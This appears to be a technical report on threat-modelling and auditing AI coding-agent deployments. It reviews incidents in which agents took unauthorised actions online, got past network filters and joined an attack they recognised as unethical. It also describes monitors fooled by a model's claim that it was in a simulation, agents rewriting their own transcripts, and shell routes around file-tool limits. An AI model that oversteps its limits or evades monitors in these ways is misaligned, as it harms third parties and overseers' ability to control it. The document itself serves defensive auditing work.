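On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so no network boundary had failed. The model instead crossed the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions online. Anthropic did not specify in its summary what was supposed to enforce that boundary, so the fault remains undetermined.

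OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when an agent got past a network filter. The filter shows that OpenAI had considered outgoing connections, so the remaining possibilities are that it was misconfigured or that it was insufficient even as intended. To tell which, an investigator would have to compare the filter's settings with the intended ones. If they matched, the filter was insufficient, and correcting the settings would not prevent a repeat.

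| Incident | Assumed boundary | Connection that existed | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, message board | Separate containers isolate the agents | A shared package service | Probably a missing surface |
| OpenAI, internet access in July | The package service only delivers packages | The service could contact other addresses for an agent | Insufficient control |
| Anthropic, four incidents | The test environment has no internet access | An open connection | Misconfigured control, possibly without an agreed owner |
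| Meta | The evaluator's set-up gives no internet access | An open connection | Misconfigured control |
| Google | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model takes only authorised actions online | Deliberate internet access | Undetermined |
| OpenAI, 20 September | The filter blocks forbidden connections | A way past the filter | Misconfigured or insufficient control |

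### Whether the models' behaviour was to blame

This classification treats the incidents as failures of containment. A critic could reply that the models should not have attacked anyone, however the developers had configured the network, because being able to reach a system does not entitle a model to attack it.

METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found cases in which its models had earned rewards for probing their surroundings in ways the company had not intended.

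Anthropic has moved towards the critic's position. In July, it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. In September, it wrote that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but had little effect on its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

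However, a threat model should treat bad behaviour by the agent as a threat. Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of a threat, "malicious or otherwise", already includes it. The critic has identified why the agents tried to get out, but not why they succeeded. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Better-behaved models would still need isolation. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how well these figures apply to real conditions. Even a much lower rate would matter to a company that runs the same test thousands of times.

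A model's behaviour also depends on the software and instructions around it. OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. A threat model for the released product is therefore of little use for assessing the same model in a test environment.

Some controls also depend on the model's behaviour. Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught such behaviour. A threat model should record which monitors rely on the agent's account of its actions.

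The objection is strongest for the UK AI Security Institute's test, where internet access was deliberate, and for OpenAI's July breach, where capable and persistent agents defeated a control that someone had considered. It is weakest for the tests at Irregular, because Mythos 5 could not have published its package without an internet connection, whether or not it treated the environment as a simulation.

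## Auditing coverage across every surface

OpenAI's agents passed messages through a route that probably nobody had listed as a risk, so testing every listed control would not have exposed it. A coverage audit is meant to find such routes before an agent does.

Coverage is the share of a system's actual surfaces for which the threat model states threats and controls and somebody has tested those controls. If an auditor counts only the surfaces in the threat model, any finished model will appear to cover 100% of them, no matter how many surfaces it omits.

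### A list from outside the threat model

*AgentCap* (2026) describes software that controls which permissions an agent may hold at once. Its analyser looks for combinations of permissions that could let private data leak, and it found a permission in a banking policy that no agent could ever obtain. But the analyser works from the same policy that the software enforces, so it misses any tool the policy omits.

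Two other papers start from outside lists. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each in coding agents. They judged 65 missing, mostly protections such as resource limits and a log the agent cannot alter. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 paths by which an agent's action can take effect, based on how real harnesses work.

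Neither list describes a particular product, so a team still needs its own inventory. The lists are most useful afterwards, for checking what the inventory missed. For example, guardscope's paths include one where a tool server sends a request back to the harness, and another where the harness writes a file directly from the model's text without any tool call. An analyst who thinks of an agent as something that calls tools could easily miss both.

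The audit has five steps:

1. Find the surfaces from code, configuration, credentials and running systems.
2. Trace what each surface can reach.
3. Fill in a table of surfaces against questions.
4. Test every filled cell.
5. Compare the inventory with what the logs show running.

### Finding surfaces and tracing their reach

No single source would reveal all eight surfaces of the example agent.

| Source | What to look for | What it reveals in Release 3 | What it can miss |
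|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Places where the harness registers a tool, starts a program or agent, or saves notes | File tools, shell, sub-agents, persistent memory | Tools that a developer adds later |
| Configuration | Tool servers, hooks, plug-ins, sandbox exceptions | Tool server | Services behind the tool server |
| Credentials | Every token the agent or its tools can use, and who issued it | Remote service that holds the bug reports | Surfaces that need no credential |
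| Running systems | Processes, open connections, the tools that a live server offers | Processes started by the shell, background jobs | Anything that did not run during the inspection |

Software can do some of this work. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that reads a project's Python code, MCP settings and credential files. It can also connect to a running tool server and list the server's tools without calling them, and it flags a tool whose name closely resembles one on another server. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that a scan of this kind can reveal a missing log, approval step or version pin, but cannot guarantee that those present will work when the agent runs.

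For the second step, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends inspecting the authority of a running process instead of relying on the architecture diagram. The auditor lists every destructive action the process can take without a new human decision, including actions it can take through other services, by creating credentials, or by changing the policy itself. For each action, the auditor records which identity enforces the limit, what the action can affect, and the observed evidence of whether the system permits it. The auditor also checks whether any identity available to the agent can delete both the main data and the backups.

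Tracing what the agent can reach often adds surfaces to the inventory. For example, a build service that compiles the agent's branches would be a ninth surface. The figures below assume that the example company has no such service.

### Eight surfaces and five questions

The auditor asks the same five questions about every surface:

- Authority: what can it do, and what limits that?
- Untrusted input: whose text can reach it, and how does the system handle that text?
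- Confinement: what still holds if the surface misbehaves?
- Approval: which actions need somebody's consent?
- Logging: what record shows what it did?

A cell counts as filled when the threat model states the threat and the control, or explains, in a way someone else can check, why the question does not apply. The table includes surfaces with any of the four scope statuses, because even a part excluded with a named owner has an interface the company must control.

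Eight surfaces and five questions give 40 cells. The Release 1 threat model fills the 15 cells for its three surfaces. Suppose the auditor tests those 15 controls on Release 3 and three of them fail.

| Surface | Authority | Untrusted input | Confinement | Approval | Logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tools | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Shell | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
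| Processes started by the shell | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Tool server | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Remote service | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Sub-agents | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Background jobs | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Persistent memory | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The shell fails the audit's check on untrusted input because strangers' bug reports can now influence its commands. The spawned processes fail the check on authority because they inherit a token in an environment variable, although they are listed in the threat model as holding no credentials. They also fail the check on logging because nothing records which program changed which file. The company's old tests would have missed all three failures, since they checked only that the file tools and the sandbox blocked certain files.

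The three possible measures are:

- Filled cells against the threat model's own list: 15 ÷ 15 = 100%
- Filled cells against the inventory: 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5%
- Cells that passed a test against the inventory: 12 ÷ 40 = 30%

Only the 30% figure is verified coverage. The gap between 100% and 37.5% comes from surfaces that nobody reviewed, which the company needs to analyse. The gap between 37.5% and 30% comes from controls that do not work, which it needs to repair.

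Omissions are also easier to see in a table than in a list. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that works on a fluid simulation program but must not read the files that hold a research group's unpublished models. Roy kept separate lists of forbidden commands for one protected folder and one protected file, and nothing compared the two. After five weeks and 556 rules, 15 commands blocked for the folder could still open the file. A table with one row per command and one column per target would have shown these omissions as 15 empty cells.

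The percentage depends on how the auditor divides the system. Adding the build service as a ninth surface would lower the filled share to 15 of 45, or 33.3%, without making the agent any less safe. A team could also raise its score to 20 of 45, or 44.4%, by splitting the file tools into a reading tool and an editing tool, both already reviewed. Coverage figures are therefore comparable only when they use the same inventory and the same questions. A company should publish the table along with the percentage.

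### Weighting cells by possible harm

An unweighted count gives a missing log for the remote service the same weight as an unrestricted credential in every sub-agent. It also gives a team an incentive to fill the easiest cells first.

Suppose the auditor gives a weight of 10 to five cells where a failure could expose credentials or let a stranger run commands, and a weight of 1 to the other 35. The five are untrusted input to the shell, the authority of spawned processes, the authority of the tool server, untrusted input from the tool server, and the authority of sub-agents. The total weight is 35 + 50 = 85. Both heavily weighted cells that Release 1 filled have failed, so the 12 verified cells each have a weight of 1, and verified coverage falls from 30% to 12 ÷ 85, or about 14%.

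The weights also change which work should come first.

| Next piece of work | Unweighted result | Weighted result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the two heavily weighted cells that failed | 14 ÷ 40 = 35% | 32 ÷ 85 = 38% |
| Fill and test all ten cells for the remote service and background jobs | 22 ÷ 40 = 55% | 22 ÷ 85 = 26% |

The weights are judgements, and a team under pressure could lower the weight of whatever it has neglected, so someone outside the agent team should set them before testing begins. A short list of the most harmful cells that are empty or failed is probably more useful to a manager than either percentage.

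### Testing one control through every surface

Many controls are meant to protect a resource, such as a file, but cover only one route to it. *Metis* (2026), which describes a permission gate for agents, points out that an agent can produce equivalent effects through tools with different checks, so a gate must report which routes it covers. A good test therefore keeps the forbidden action the same and changes only the surface through which it is attempted.

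To test a ban on reading, the auditor creates a harmless file containing a random sentence, places it where the agent must not read, and tries to read it by every route.

| Surface | Attempt | What should refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| File tools | Open the file by its path | The harness's path check |
| Shell | Print the file | The sandbox |
| Spawned process | Run a script that opens the file | The sandbox |
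| Background job | Run the same script after the turn has ended | The sandbox |
| Tool server on the developer's computer | Call a small test tool that opens the file | The server's own limits, if it has any |
| Sub-agent | Repeat the attempts from inside the sub-agent | The same controls as for its parent |

For a tool server that another company runs, the equivalent is a harmless ticket that the developer's agent should not be able to open.

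Several precautions make the results more reliable:

- A script should issue the tool calls. If a language model declines to try, the auditor learns about the model and nothing about the control.
- The auditor should confirm that each route can read a permitted file and that the forbidden attempt really took place. Otherwise a broken tool looks like a refusal.
- The auditor should search the agent's whole context for the random sentence instead of relying on the tool's reply.
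- Each command should contain one attempt. In Roy's records, 54 of 64 refusals stopped a chain of commands in which only one part had broken a rule.
- Before the test, the auditor should confirm that the controls are running. Boundary-Bench, the test framework in *Permission Denied* (2026), probes every restriction and cancels the run if one is inactive.

Li and colleagues ran tests of this type on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, using forbidden writes instead of reads. In the mode that skips approval prompts, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project folder, but a shell command wrote there in all three products. When a real model controlled Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. An auditor who tested only the file tool would have marked that cell as passed.

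Network limits had the same weakness. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini checked the address they were about to contact, but shell commands did not. In all 45 runs, sub-agents could write outside the folder exactly when their parents could. This is good if the parent's limits are tight, but it means that delegation did not reduce authority.

These tests used isolated containers and a single language model, and the mode without prompts removes some of the normal protection. Each combination of product, mode and test had only five runs. Even when all five agree, the true rate could be as low as 57% at the 95% confidence level. The results show that the gaps exist, but they don't measure how often an agent would encounter them in normal use.

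Auditors can predict some results from documentation. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule against reading a file covers the built-in file tools and the shell commands Claude Code recognises, such as one that prints a named file. It does not cover a search of the whole folder that never names the file, or a Python script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for those cases.

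Permission rules and a sandbox together can still leave gaps. Roy classified 15 routes by which an agent could read a protected file.

| Control that covers the route | Routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The five uncovered routes were a tool server, a hook, a build recipe that prints the file, the compiler in a mode that prints its input, and the project's version history, which holds old copies. The random sentence also reveals a copy that reached the agent under another name. The auditor has to save the harmless file in the version history before testing that route.

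Roy tried only two of the 15 routes, both on decoy files, and inferred most of the others from documentation and the shell's behaviour. Such inferences can go out of date. For example, Roy lists redirecting a file into a command as a way around the permission rules, but Claude Code began checking such redirections in version 2.1.257. Each cell should therefore record the product version and whether the auditor ran a test, read the code or relied on documentation.

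Li and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this distinction matters. They tested 25 of their 116 mechanisms after judging them from documents and code. Sixteen results matched the earlier judgement, seven made it more precise, and two changed it. They deliberately chose mechanisms that documents could not settle, so testing would probably refine or change a smaller share of judgements for average cells.

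Approval, logging and lifetime need separate tests. To test approval, an auditor can make the approver fail. Li and colleagues gave the automatic reviewers in Claude Code and Codex five kinds of faulty reply, including an empty one and a dropped connection, and both reviewers blocked the action every time. But when stopping a background task, Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running. A company that relied on that report would pass a background job that should have failed.

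### What the logs reveal

The last step is to look for surfaces that the inventory missed. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes ordinary security logs, which record that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to connect, from Codex's own logs, which help explain why. Codex can export records of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results, MCP server use, and connections that its network proxy allowed or denied.

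When security software on an OpenAI employee's computer reports unusual behaviour by Codex, the company uses an AI agent to read the matching Codex logs and pass its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to see which tools and MCP servers its staff are using. The auditor can check coverage by comparing the names in these logs with those in the inventory.

| Observation | Possible explanation | Next step |
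|---|---|---|
| The tool-call log names a server that is not in the inventory | A developer added it | Add a row and answer the five questions |
| The process log shows a program that no tool call led to | A hook, a scheduled job or a service | Find out what started it and whose authority it uses |
| The network log shows an unfamiliar address | An unlisted remote service, or an attack | Trace the connection to a program |
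| A listed surface never appears in any log | Nobody uses it, or nothing records it | Use it deliberately and look for the record |

The example company could have noticed its unreviewed tool server this way the first day a developer used Release 2. Background jobs would appear in the process log as programs still running after the agent's final message.

Matching the logs takes work because a computer starts many programs unrelated to the agent. The tool in *AgentSight* (2025) follows each new process from inside the operating system's kernel and keeps only the agent and its descendants. This removes most of the unrelated processes, but it would also remove scheduled jobs and services that act for the agent, so an auditor should search for those separately.

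The logs must also be stored where the agent can't change them. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own session transcripts when run without approval prompts. A transcript is therefore useful for understanding a session but weak evidence that nothing else happened. The network log may also miss connections from programs that can bypass the proxy. OpenAI lets certain common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, so an auditor would need to check whether the log includes their connections.

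OpenAI's account shows that the comparison is possible, but OpenAI does not report how many unlisted tools or servers it has found this way. Logs also omit any surface that the agent did not use during the logged period. A surface that the agent uses in one session out of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 sessions. Auditors can therefore use logs to add rows to an inventory, but a surface's absence from the logs does not justify removing its row.

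### guardscope: a published measurement

The closest published measurement of this kind is guardscope, by Toyoda and colleagues. It measures which of an agent's actions pass through a control, such as a gateway that inspects tool calls. They compared eight arrangements, from no control to enforcement in the operating system's kernel, and worked out which of the 15 paths each should cover.

They then used a script, with no language model involved, to run the same 15 test actions under each arrangement. Before each run, the software attempted a forbidden action and waited until the control had refused it and recorded the refusal. A separate sensor in the kernel, which none of the tested components could alter, recorded what happened. The software compared the two records and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented by some other barrier.

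| Where the control sits | Paths it should check, out of 15 | Result for the 15 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool calls | 1 | Checked only the remote tool calls |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | Also prevented two direct connections |
| Permission checks in the harness, plus a gateway | 5 | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 | 7 checked, 8 bypassed |

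Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks let the company inspect each call in more detail but did not cover any more paths. Five paths, including background processes and scheduled jobs, will probably bypass any combination of checks outside the kernel.

The kernel control was ActPlane, which slows the agent by only 1.9–8.4%, according to *ActPlane* (2026). A kernel control could in principle check 13 paths, but ActPlane missed all seven tool calls because it did not monitor the relevant operations. It also missed one network message. A team that filled in its table based only on where the control sits would have overestimated the control's coverage.

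The two 7-out-of-15 results cover different actions. The harness and gateway checked the seven tool calls, and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight. If the controls worked as well together as they did separately, they would check 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues did not test this combination, but they recommend combining controls at different layers.

The measurement has large gaps. The 15 actions use only four of the 15 paths, so the figures for sub-agents, background processes and scheduled jobs come from analysis rather than measurement. An action counts as "checked" if it passed through a control, even if the control made the wrong decision. Because guardscope follows actions and not the text that prompts them, it could help to fill in the confinement and approval columns for the example agent, but not the column for untrusted input. It would not detect a hostile sentence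 in persistent memory until the agent acted on it.

A company with a high score on guardscope would still be exposed if one route were left uncovered. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which repairs the stop functions of agent frameworks, acknowledges that a single tool outside its gate can bypass it. If operating-system limits are also in place, the forgotten tool's connection fails instead of succeeding unnoticed, which is a good reason to test the confinement column first.

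### Who should audit, and what they need to see

The agent team knows the product best, but it is also likely to repeat its own assumptions. It makes sense for the agent team to fill in the answers while someone else in the company compiles the inventory and chooses the tests. The staff who manage credentials and logs are good candidates because they can see what runs, even if it isn't in the design documents. An outside auditor is worth the cost when customers rely on the result or when a failure could harm people outside the company.

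An automated auditor with broad access is also a surface and needs its own row in the table. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports an audit of nine virtual machines that ran agents for a healthcare company. The audit found four high-severity problems, including credentials in start-up files, and automated procedures fixed them the same day. The agent that carried out the audit could log in to all nine machines, so the company restricted its permissions and recorded its actions in logs that the agent could not change. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (2026) adds that a company needs continuing evidence that such an auditor is still fit to influence a release.

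An outside auditor needs more than the threat model and a demonstration. The company should provide:

- the exact versions of the harness, model, tool servers and sandbox, in a form the auditor can run
- the settings in force, including exceptions and developers' own changes
- the owner, permissions and expiry date of every credential, but not its secret value
- process, network and tool-call logs from a system the agent cannot alter, with any gaps marked
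- evidence that the named owner of each excluded part accepts responsibility for it
- the tests that failed, as well as those that passed

Many companies would struggle to supply the logs. In *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), coding agents had the highest average auditability score of any agent type, at only 34.6 out of 100.

Auditors need the right to run tests as much as they need documents. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents did not cover safeguards, so METR could not confirm that the repairs worked. guardscope records a fingerprint of every software component it uses, so an outsider can repeat a measurement on identical software and compare the results.

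An auditor who starts with the company's threat model will tend to look for the surfaces it lists. It is better to finish compiling the inventory from the code, settings, credentials and running system before reading the threat model.

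## Keeping the threat model current between releases

An audit describes an agent as it was on the day of the audit. The next day, a developer may add a tool server or give an existing one a token with broader permissions.

Authority drift is a change in what a deployed agent can do or is permitted to do, and it can happen even when the agent's model and code stay the same. According to *AgentRiskBOM*, a paper from June 2026, the causes include a new tool that can write data, broader credentials, persistent memory, contact with outside services, fewer approvals and a changed tool description.

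A team's existing tests may not catch a change that gives an agent too much authority. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) gives an invented example of a company that is replacing workspace-wide credentials with narrower ones for each task. A coding agent working from an old branch adds a connector to another service and reuses the workspace token. The connector does what the developer asked, and the tests pass because they run against a stand-in that authorises every tool. However, the deployed agent now has more authority than its task allows.

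*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar term for a different problem, in which an agent's behaviour drifts past its limits over a series of tool calls. This can happen while the agent's permissions stay the same, so comparing two versions of its settings would not reveal it.

### Events that should reopen a threat model

*Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) lists nine conditions for updating a threat model. The most obvious is a planned feature or change of architecture. The team should revise the model while designing the feature and publish the revision when the feature ships. Other conditions include a security incident and evidence that users lack the knowledge to operate the product as intended. A lost sale can also count if the customer mentioned security.

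Several of the conditions arise outside the company. An attack on another product may reveal a new tactic, or a new script may make an old one common. An operating system may also add a feature that changes the risk. Kohnfelder and Shostack give the example of Microsoft Recall, which began recording messages that other software had stored only in encrypted form.

This list is for software in general, and a team could read "new features" too narrowly for an agent. An administrator can issue a token with broader permissions without a release, and few people would call that a feature. A team with an agent should therefore add five events to the list.

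| Event | Why the old analysis may no longer hold | Example agent |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed tool | The agent can cause new effects, or new text can influence its old tools | Release 2 connects the bug tracker |
| Wider credentials | An unchanged tool can reach more | The tracker token gains permission to delete bug reports |
| New delegation | A component that nobody assessed can use the agent's authority | Release 3 adds sub-agents |
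| Persistent memory | Text from one session can influence later ones | Release 3 keeps notes |
| Fewer approvals or weaker limits | A control that the threat model relies on has gone | An administrator lets blocked commands run outside the sandbox without a prompt |

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, sort such changes into six classes, two of which are missing from the table. One is a change to the model, its instructions or the harness, and the other is a new phase of a task. An agent that moves from testing code to deploying it can do more serious damage, even though its model, harness and tools are the same. If the example company had approved its agent only for editing and testing, it should reopen the threat model when it lets the agent deploy code. GitLab, which makes software development tools, similarly tells its teams in its *Threat Modeling HowTo*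 to revisit a threat model when the deployment context changes.

An approval can also lose its value while every setting stays the same. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that took over an engineer's place in an approval process. The engineer still counted as the required second person but no longer made the decision. The settings would list two approvers before and after the change, so a team has to ask who actually reads the requests.

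### Calendar reviews and event-driven reviews

A company can review its threat model at fixed intervals or whenever one of these events happens. If changes come at random times, each one waits an average of six months for an annual review, or about six and a half weeks for a quarterly one. That is slow for an agent that uses outside tool servers, which can change soon after publication, as Kraishan's census showed.

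An event-driven review can happen before a change takes effect, but only if somebody notices the change and recognises its importance. The administrator who widens a token's permissions may never have read the threat model. Some risks also grow without any single event, for example as attackers get better at misusing a common feature.

Kohnfelder and Shostack include a periodic review, such as an annual one, alongside their event triggers. The review can find changes that the triggers missed. Like a coverage audit, it should start with a new inventory of the running system. If the inventory contains an unrecorded tool server, the team should also find out why no trigger caught it. A company that keeps finding missed changes needs better triggers, and probably more frequent reviews until it has them.

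### AgentRiskBOM: a record of an agent's authority

A software bill of materials lists a product's packages so that a company can check them for known flaws. It might show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can send an e-mail without approval. AgentRiskBOM is a machine-readable record of what an agent has the authority to do. It refers to the software bill of materials instead of replacing it.

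The record has ten groups of fields. To see how they change, suppose the example company adds sub-agents to Release 2 before the other features of Release 3. One sub-agent runs on a second vendor's model.

| Field group | Typical fields | Release 2 | With sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
| Model | Provider, model, hosting | One vendor | Two vendors |
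| Prompts and policy | Fingerprints of prompts, trusted boundaries | One system prompt | A separate prompt for sub-agents |
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, risk tier | File tools, shell, bug tracker | Also a tool that starts sub-agents |
| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity, retention | One conversation history | A history for each sub-agent |
| Orchestration | Maximum steps, network access, sandboxing | 100 steps | 100 steps for each agent |
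| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, approvals, emergency stop | Developer approves commands outside the sandbox | No approval for sub-agents' commands |
| Inter-agent | Delegation, shared memory, identity | No delegation | Sub-agents use the parent's identity and permissions |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals | All tool calls | Main agent's tool calls only |
| Provenance | Code version, signature, links to other inventories | Signed record | New signed record |

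If the company built the sub-agents from packages it already used, the software bill of materials would be identical for both versions.

The AgentRiskBOM tool checks that each record has the right format, then compares the two records field by field and labels each difference by type, such as an added tool or a removed approval. A company can run this comparison in its build pipeline and set the pipeline to stop when the comparison finds certain types of difference. Here, it should stop for the delegation, the missing approval and the missing logs, but not for the new version number.

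The company could fix two of these problems by requiring the same approvals for sub-agents and logging their calls. It could also narrow their permissions. The next comparison would still show that delegation had been added, and somebody would have to decide whether the threat model covers this change.

The tool also suggests controls. For example, it recommends least privilege, human approval, an emergency stop and tamper-resistant logs for an agent with high autonomy and tools in the top two risk tiers.

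### What the AgentRiskBOM evaluation measured

*AgentRiskBOM* reports tests on records for 13 open-source agents, including OpenHands, AutoGPT and Aider, using 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories. The tests checked whether each record had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk in each category that applied to the agent. AgentRiskBOM records had these fields for 100% of the applicable categories, compared with 10.5% for software bills of materials and 20.9% for AI bills of materials, which describe models and training data.

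The 100% figure is weak evidence because the same two people who wrote the paper chose the categories, decided which fields each one needed, and wrote the schema containing those fields. They could easily have corrected a lower score by adding the missing fields. The 10.5% figure is more informative, though unsurprising, because software inventories weren't designed to record approvals or delegation. A company that has only a software inventory needs another record, but an independent list of risks might reveal gaps in this schema too.

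The paper tests the comparison with up to three random changes to each agent's record, 33 in total, such as adding tools, raising autonomy levels, removing approvals and turning off logging. The software found every change and assigned it the correct type. Each change altered a field that the software was built to compare, so this resembles an ordinary software test more than a trial on real deployments. The paper's list of change types does not mention new delegation, the most important difference in the sub-agent example. The paper also reports no test with harmless changes, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

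The comparison finds only declared changes. If a developer connects a tool server and nobody updates the record, the two versions match and the release goes ahead. Software should therefore generate as much of the record as possible from code, settings and credentials. Teams can find some of the rest in runtime logs. For example, *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a check that flags new kinds of action that no recorded grant accounts for.

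AgentRiskBOM also gives each agent a risk score out of 100, based on its autonomy, its most powerful tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, its memory and the weakness of its controls. The paper compares this score with a second one that uses different weights. The two scores ranked the agents fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", to only six of the 13 agents (46%). A company that blocked every release labelled "High" would therefore make different decisions depending on the formula. It is safer to block specific changes, such as a removed approval, and use the score only to decide which agents to review first. AgentRiskBOM likewise recommends the score for triage, not certification.

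### Automated threat modelling in build pipelines

AgentRiskBOM compares descriptions of an agent, while other tools look for threats in the code itself. Leath and Huang's scanner, TITO, examines each pull request, a proposed code change that other developers can inspect before merging it. TITO posts the threats it finds as a comment and blocks the merge if any reaches a severity the team has chosen. In their demonstration, TITO scanned an agent with five tools in about three seconds and found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats.

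Leath and Huang also write that every agent with tool access has critical findings. If so, a rule that blocks changes whenever a full scan reports a critical finding would block every change to such an agent, and its developers would soon turn the rule off. TITO can instead compare the proposed version with the existing one and report only threats that the change introduces or materially alters, which should greatly reduce repeated alerts.

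If the pipeline compares each change only with the version before it, changes can add up without any one of them crossing the threshold, because every merge sets a new baseline. For example, a team could add a tool in March, a wider token in April and persistent memory in May. The pipeline should therefore also compare the current version with the last one a person approved.

TITO also reads code, so it would miss an administrator widening a token's permissions on the bug tracker's website. Leath and Huang say it covers only the first three of MAESTRO's seven layers, and that a feature to detect outdated threat models is planned. They report that developers who see these comparisons add checks earlier, but they give no figures and do not measure the scanner's accuracy.

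The evidence on other automated tools is better, although none of it comes from repeated use in a pipeline. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested ThreMoLIA, their own tool that uses a language model to find threats, on two applications with 70 known flaws. Its best results covered 65 of the flaws (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's older rule-based tool, which missed all ten flaws in one application's AI support feature.

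On the larger application, ThreMoLIA's best result combined two configurations that also had project documents. Without those documents, it covered 53 of the 70 flaws (76%), still well ahead of Microsoft's tool. The score did not count false alarms, which matter a lot in a tool that runs on every change. Both tools also received a prepared data-flow diagram of each application, so the experiment does not show whether either would detect an outdated diagram.

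A tool that starts from the code avoids that dependence. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads a code repository and produces attack trees. A panel of language models, with some expert review, scored its threats, trees and countermeasures at 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1. The panel judged only 29% of the system's links to catalogued attack techniques defensible, compared with 63% when the same language model was given a single request. The fault therefore lies mainly in the matching software, which a later version could replace.

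ThreatForest produces an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. People have to check this output, so the system pauses at three points for a specialist's corrections. Because that is too much to read for every pull request, ThreatForest is better suited to the first draft of a threat model, or to a periodic review, than to a gate that runs several times a day.

Automated tools can also miss problems with authority itself. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three methods designed for AI systems to a company's e-mail and reporting software. All three, including the one that came with software to identify threats, missed excessive agency, OWASP's category for systems with more freedom to act than they need. The study covered only one system, but excessive agency is the category closest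 to authority drift. Seven of the company's developers said they would need the results in their existing ticket system, with a clear owner for each.

GitLab staff use an AI agent to draft threat models and to add threats when a feature changes, but people approve the results. The feature's developers check the draft against how the feature works, and the security team then reviews it. GitLab tells staff that the agent's output is never final and that smaller models produce noticeably weaker results, but it does not report how many threats the agent misses.

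The threat model should refer to a function or setting by name instead of by line number. Adding one line near the top of a file moves everything below it, so line-number references to that code become wrong.

### Which changes need a person

Suppose the example company's developers merge 200 changes a month, four of which widen the agent's authority. A security specialist who spent 20 minutes on each change would need about 67 hours a month and would probably start skimming. Now suppose the pipeline sends the specialist only 12 changes, including three of the four that matter. The reviews take four hours, but one change that widens the agent's authority goes unreviewed each month. A quarterly inventory would reveal it about six and a half weeks late on average. That delay may be tolerable for a tool that reads public documentation, but not for one that can delete customers' data, so the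 company should check its most powerful surfaces more often.

Zhang and Zhang point out that a filter comparing fingerprints of the agent's entire state would detect every change but reject many harmless ones. A filter comparing only the list of tools would produce fewer alarms but miss changes in delegation, instructions, enforcement and the phase of a task. They propose that a user's grant of permission fix both a ceiling on the agent's authority and a list of changes that do not invalidate the grant. Authority can then shrink freely and can grow within the ceiling with suitable evidence, but only a new grant can raise the ceiling. Their argument is formal, and they have not measured how often the scheme would interrupt useful work.

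The same idea gives a workable rule for threat models. A person should approve a change before it takes effect if it does any of the following:

- It lets the agent, or anything acting for it, reach data or cause an effect that the approved threat model does not cover.
- It lets new people supply text that the agent reads, or sends data to new recipients.
- It removes or weakens an approval, a limit or a log.
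- It replaces a part whose behaviour the threat model relies on, such as the language model.
- The comparison software cannot classify it.

Other changes can go ahead once the automated tests pass, and the pipeline updates the record.

| Change | Does a person decide? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An install script uses a different compiler | No | The same sandbox limits apply |
| The tracker token loses permission to comment | No | The agent has less authority |
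| The tracker token gains permission to delete | Yes | The agent can cause a new effect |
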